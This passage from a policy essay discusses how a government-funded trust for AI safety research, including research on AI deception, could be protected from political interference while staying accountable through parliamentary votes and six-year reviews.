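The government could shrink the programme. If a third of its £9 million came from the share that ministers steer, ministers could cut £3 million, and the trustees would have to decide whether to replace it. The other £6 million would continue as long as the trustees still wanted to fund the work and applicants kept winning competitions.

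Ministers with a majority in parliament could end the programme, but they would have to pass a bill, whereas Lutnick needed only an announcement. The House of Lords could delay most bills for about a year but not block them. The government would have to say openly that it wanted less research on whether AI systems deceive people, and researchers would have time to argue back or find other money.

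The rules also don't deal well with people who are cautious about displeasing the government. A trustee who hoped for another public appointment might turn against the topic without being told to. Researchers might describe a project on deception as one on hacking, because deceptive systems can also be a security risk. Some of that relabelling would be harmless. But if applicants changed the research to match the label, the government would get much of what it wanted without overruling anyone. The trustees could watch for this by comparing the subjects of applications from year to year.

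### The case against so much protection

The government in the example might be right. Research on deception could turn out to be a dead end, and the trustees might keep funding it because their friends and former students work on it. Three of the trustees would come from academies whose members could benefit from the grants, and parliament's committee would probably ask the same experts whom to appoint. Open competition wouldn't help if the assessors shared the applicants' assumptions, and publishing reasons wouldn't help if everyone in the field found them convincing.

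This danger is greater in a small field. If the trust paid for most of a country's AI safety research, few researchers would risk criticising its choices. The conflict rules could make this worse by excluding company employees, some of whom know from experience that a popular idea doesn't work. The trust could reserve some money for teams that try to disprove earlier results, and require every large grant to have at least one assessor from another field. Neither measure would guarantee that the trustees changed their minds.

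Voters also have a claim on public money. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that officials who use the president's power must be removable, so that they remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). A research trust can't fine or ban anyone, so his argument applies less strongly to it than to a regulator. But the trust would still spend public money on one view of the future when other people might prefer to fund hospitals or different AI research.

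Being close to political power has practical benefits too. Some people told the Associated Press that the American center might gain prominence and perhaps money from working with the White House. Even excellent research would not make anyone much safer if it never reached a minister. But ministers can read the trust's findings without choosing who produces them, so the need to reach them is a good reason for regular briefings but only a weak reason for political control of the grants.

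A scheduled review would give voters a way to change the trust's direction without letting ministers intervene in individual grants. Every six years, a panel that included foreign scientists and people from outside the field would examine whether the research had been useful, whether the list of subjects still made sense and whether the same teams kept winning grants. Nobody with a grant from the trust could sit on the panel. The government would have to respond within six months, and parliament would vote on any changes to the trust's purpose, the list of subjects or the ministers' share.

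If the trust closed unless parliament renewed it, a government could end it by doing nothing, and researchers would start to leave a year or two before each vote. If the trust continued unchanged by default, a government could ignore the review. This is the smaller risk, provided that parliament has to hold the vote. Alberta's medical foundation also had reviews every six years, and the province abolished its trustees anyway, so a review can offer an impatient government an alternative to abolition but can't force it to wait.

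A trust designed to spend its money in ten years would need only one full review, in the fifth year, when it would have some results to judge and half its money left to redirect. A closing date also weakens the democratic objection, because voters who dislike the trust's choices would be bound by them for at most ten years. Voters would have a better reason to demand more control over a permanent trust, because its founders would be deciding how future generations should study AI systems that do not exist yet.
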